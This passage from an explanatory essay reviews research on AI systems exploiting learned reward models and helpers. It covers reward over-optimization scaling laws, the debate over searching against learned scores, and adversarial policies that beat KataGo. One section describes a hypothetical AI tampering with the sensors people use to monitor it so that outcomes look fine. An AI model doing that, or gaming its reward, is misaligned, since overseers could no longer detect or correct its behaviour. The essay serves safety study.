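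*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes this as a main system exploiting a helper. The main system needs neither hostile intent nor an understanding of the helper, because the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". The essay rates several ways of training and checking AI by how likely the main system is to exploit its helpers.

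| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are the essay's judgments, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are sensible. Training a system to imitate examples doesn't reward answers that merely score well, though it also limits the system's abilities to about the human level. An inspection tool provides no training signal, but its results still have some influence on training if developers use them to decide when to stop or which settings to change. The main system can then become tuned to pass the inspection, much as researchers overfit to a test set they use too often.

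The essay also discusses a proposal similar to Pope's idea of steering away from dangerous inputs. In this proposal, a model trained by imitation answers a hard question by sending simpler questions to copies of itself. Its answer depends on theirs, so it has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But it also has unusually good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

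### The most facelike image

The difference between imitating examples and maximizing a score is also central to a dispute about computer-generated faces. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one could ruin the future. An AI that cared about everything people value except avoiding boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet networks trained on photographs don't leave out noses. She showed eight generated faces, not specially selected, and all looked normal. Almost none of the faces on the website she used had strange anatomy, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, Grace thinks it might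 carry out her values better than she does.

Nate Soares replied on Twitter that he would be impressed when the image a network rates as most facelike looks human. A reader of Grace's post objected that nobody uses face generators that way. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and setting them all to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary face. Others answered that the relevant network is one that scores how facelike an image is. For example, someone who wants a brilliant essay wants the one that a good measure of quality would rank highest, rather than the most probable one, which might be a single word.

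Each side is right about the kind of network it has in mind. How a network was trained also affects whether the images it scores highly look right. Salvatore and colleagues' searches produced noise from ordinary classifiers but recognizable animals from the most robust ones.

A fuller reply came from Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They accept that some differences between an AI's values and human values are harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let U′(s) be the AI's estimate of it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks s′, the outcome with the highest estimate, and the best outcome is really s*, then

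U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

If the AI's estimate for every outcome is within ε of the true value, its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many outcomes it compares. But training on examples usually gives only a small average error, not a small error on every outcome. Suppose there are a million plans with true values between 0 and 1, and the estimates are within 0.01 for all but one worthless plan, which the AI overrates by 10. The average error is still only about 0.01, but an AI that always picks the highest estimate will pick the worthless plan. If it instead picks at random from the 1,000 plans with the highest estimates, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that plan.

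Jenner and Treutlein expect uneven errors like these. In their main example, an AI tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward model trained on human ratings could be accurate in ordinary situations and still give a high score to this one. Even a model that reproduced human ratings perfectly would do so, because the tampering would also fool the people giving the ratings. They say face generators show only that AI can imitate existing examples. For tasks beyond human ability there are no examples to imitate, and the obvious alternative is to search for whatever a learned model scores highest.

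Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubted that an AI would search in this way. He argued that an agent uses its values to judge what happens in the world, and doesn't try to make its own judgments as favorable as possible. Turner doesn't, for example, look for the romantic relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of a good relationship. He accepted that he would be strongly inclined to follow such a plan if it occurred to him, but he expected that it wouldn't, and that he wouldn't want to look for it. Another commenter guessed that an image designed to activate a person's face recognition as strongly as possible would look very strange too. People still recognize faces well because they rarely see such images.

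Grace has to assume that AI systems will mostly imitate, or at least won't search far beyond their training examples. Soares, Jenner and Treutlein have to assume that people will want results beyond those examples and will get them by searching hard against learned scores, and that this search can find inputs whose scores are badly wrong. Turner replies that an error does little harm if the part of the system that proposes plans rarely proposes one that exploits it.

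That assumption becomes harder to defend as a system considers more plans. If one proposed plan in 10,000 is badly overrated, a system that compares ten plans per decision will encounter a badly overrated plan in about 0.1 percent of its decisions, while a system that compares a million will encounter one in almost every decision.

### True score against learned score

Researchers can measure how much harm such a search does in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimized against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights as the standard of truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 percent of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights.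 They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model's weights change so that it tends to write answers with higher scores. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fit the true score well:

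best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score R starts at zero, rises to a peak, and then falls while the small reward model's score keeps rising. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas therefore give the share of the peak gain that remains at any distance.

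| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 times | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1.5 times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β in both formulas, so the true score fell more slowly. The true score peaked at nearly the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights.

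Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of learned score then brings half a point of true score on average, so the true score keeps rising, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens because optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the reward model might keep rewarding extra length well after the extra length stopped helping.

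The decline was gradual, which is good evidence for the optimists. A developer who went slightly past the peak would lose very little. But the learned score keeps rising after the peak, so the developer needs fresh human ratings or some other independent check to detect the decline. The curves are averages over many prompts, which could hide abrupt failures on some of them. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work that found sudden transitions in some other environments. They also warn that their formulas may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

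The problem also occurs with direct alignment methods, which train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of a true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

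### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by at most

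σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N normally distributed rewards is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average, so the data can't support a larger gain than that.

With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the data set a limit of about 3.6σ and stop supporting further gains once K passes about 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.2σ.

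In one experiment, researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true scores and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true score for each smaller model. For the smallest size, a curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 99.2 percent of the variation. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, and one based on √M explained only 80.3 percent. With noisy labels, the ln M curve fitted the smallest models slightly better than the √(ln M) curve. The results clearly show that more data bring rapidly diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

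Their proof also shows that optimizing a learned score doesn't have to lower the true quality of the answers. In the proof, each answer's score is its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer nobody has compared gets the average score. The average score of the chosen answers then equals their average true reward, however the optimizer chooses. Optimizing harder might stop helping, but it can't make the answers worse. True quality therefore falls only if the reward model gives some unfamiliar answers higher scores than the evidence justifies, much as an image classifier confidently labels noise as a cat. Aouad and colleagues cite work published between 2023 and 2025 in which more cautious scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced over-optimization.

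### Planners with a fixed objective

A planner could do much more damage than a chatbot that writes answers of the wrong length. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied AIs that choose actions for their consequences, according to a fixed objective that doesn't quite match what people want. They note that most known cases of AIs exploiting flawed objectives have been harmless, and that developers could usually fix the objective afterwards. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the AI's competence.

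Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This resembles the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves, but overshooting could be far worse here, since nobody can correct the objective after an irreversible catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues think their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. Turner questions an earlier step in the reasoning, because he doubts that a trained agent would search for whatever maximizes a fixed score.

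### Go programs beaten by trained opponents

The best-known failures of this kind in a highly capable system come from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, then searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

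In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could see how KataGo's network evaluated positions but not its weights. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into serious mistakes, not by playing well. Human experts learned to copy the trick and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

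In the main version, the opponent builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's position worsens over many moves, so it has many chances to save the ring. But according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still predicts a win many moves after its loss has become irreversible.

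David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a cause in the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*. To judge whether a group is in danger, a player counts the empty points next to it. Wu thinks the network does this by passing partial counts from each stone to its neighbors. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a large ring the counts can circulate, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and overestimates the ring's safety. When Wu edited such positions to break the ring but kept the rest similar, the error disappeared. Large rings probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so learning a better method would have improved the network's training performance very little.

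This failure differs from an invisible change to a photograph because a human player can easily see the ring. But it has the same basic cause as many other failures that testing misses. A method that works in over 99.9 percent of cases looks reliable until an opponent deliberately produces the remaining cases.

### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained networks against newly trained opponents. They also tried their own form of adversarial training, which alternated nine times between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. The table includes one figure from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the project.

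| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, not repaired | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, repaired | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, repaired | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, repaired | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, repaired again | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last opponent from that training | 65,536 | 42% |
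| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The repairs worked against the attacks used in training. The network from the ninth round beat all the earlier opponents, so it hadn't forgotten old defenses while learning new ones. But the separately trained opponent beat it with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the network. To a person, the new rings looked only slightly different from the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

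Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The new version still lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design can't fully explain the counting error Wu described. His point about rare training positions still stands, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that plays only against copies of itself gets too little variety.

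In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. A KataGo developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions. It decides who wins in the positions used for the attack, but changing the rule in the network's input doesn't change its predictions there. Ordinary adversarial images expose sharp changes in the learned function where there should be none. Here the function stays the same despite a sharp change in the correct answer, so making the network smoother wouldn't help.

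More search gradually reduced the opponents' win rates, and the gift attack weakened especially fast. KataGo is a planner, but searching longer mostly corrects its network's errors instead of exploiting them, because the rules of Go let it work out the real consequences of each move. A planner that can check its plans only against a learned score would lack this protection. Even in Go, the protection is incomplete. The May 2024 network lost most of its games to the larger ring attack, even with about a thousand times the search it needs to play better than any human.

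That was the newest KataGo network Tseng and colleagues tested. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions further work since then, through 2025, on blind spots and misjudged positions. The page also lists special networks for small boards, large boards and a single famous Go problem, but none designed to withstand opponents trained against it.
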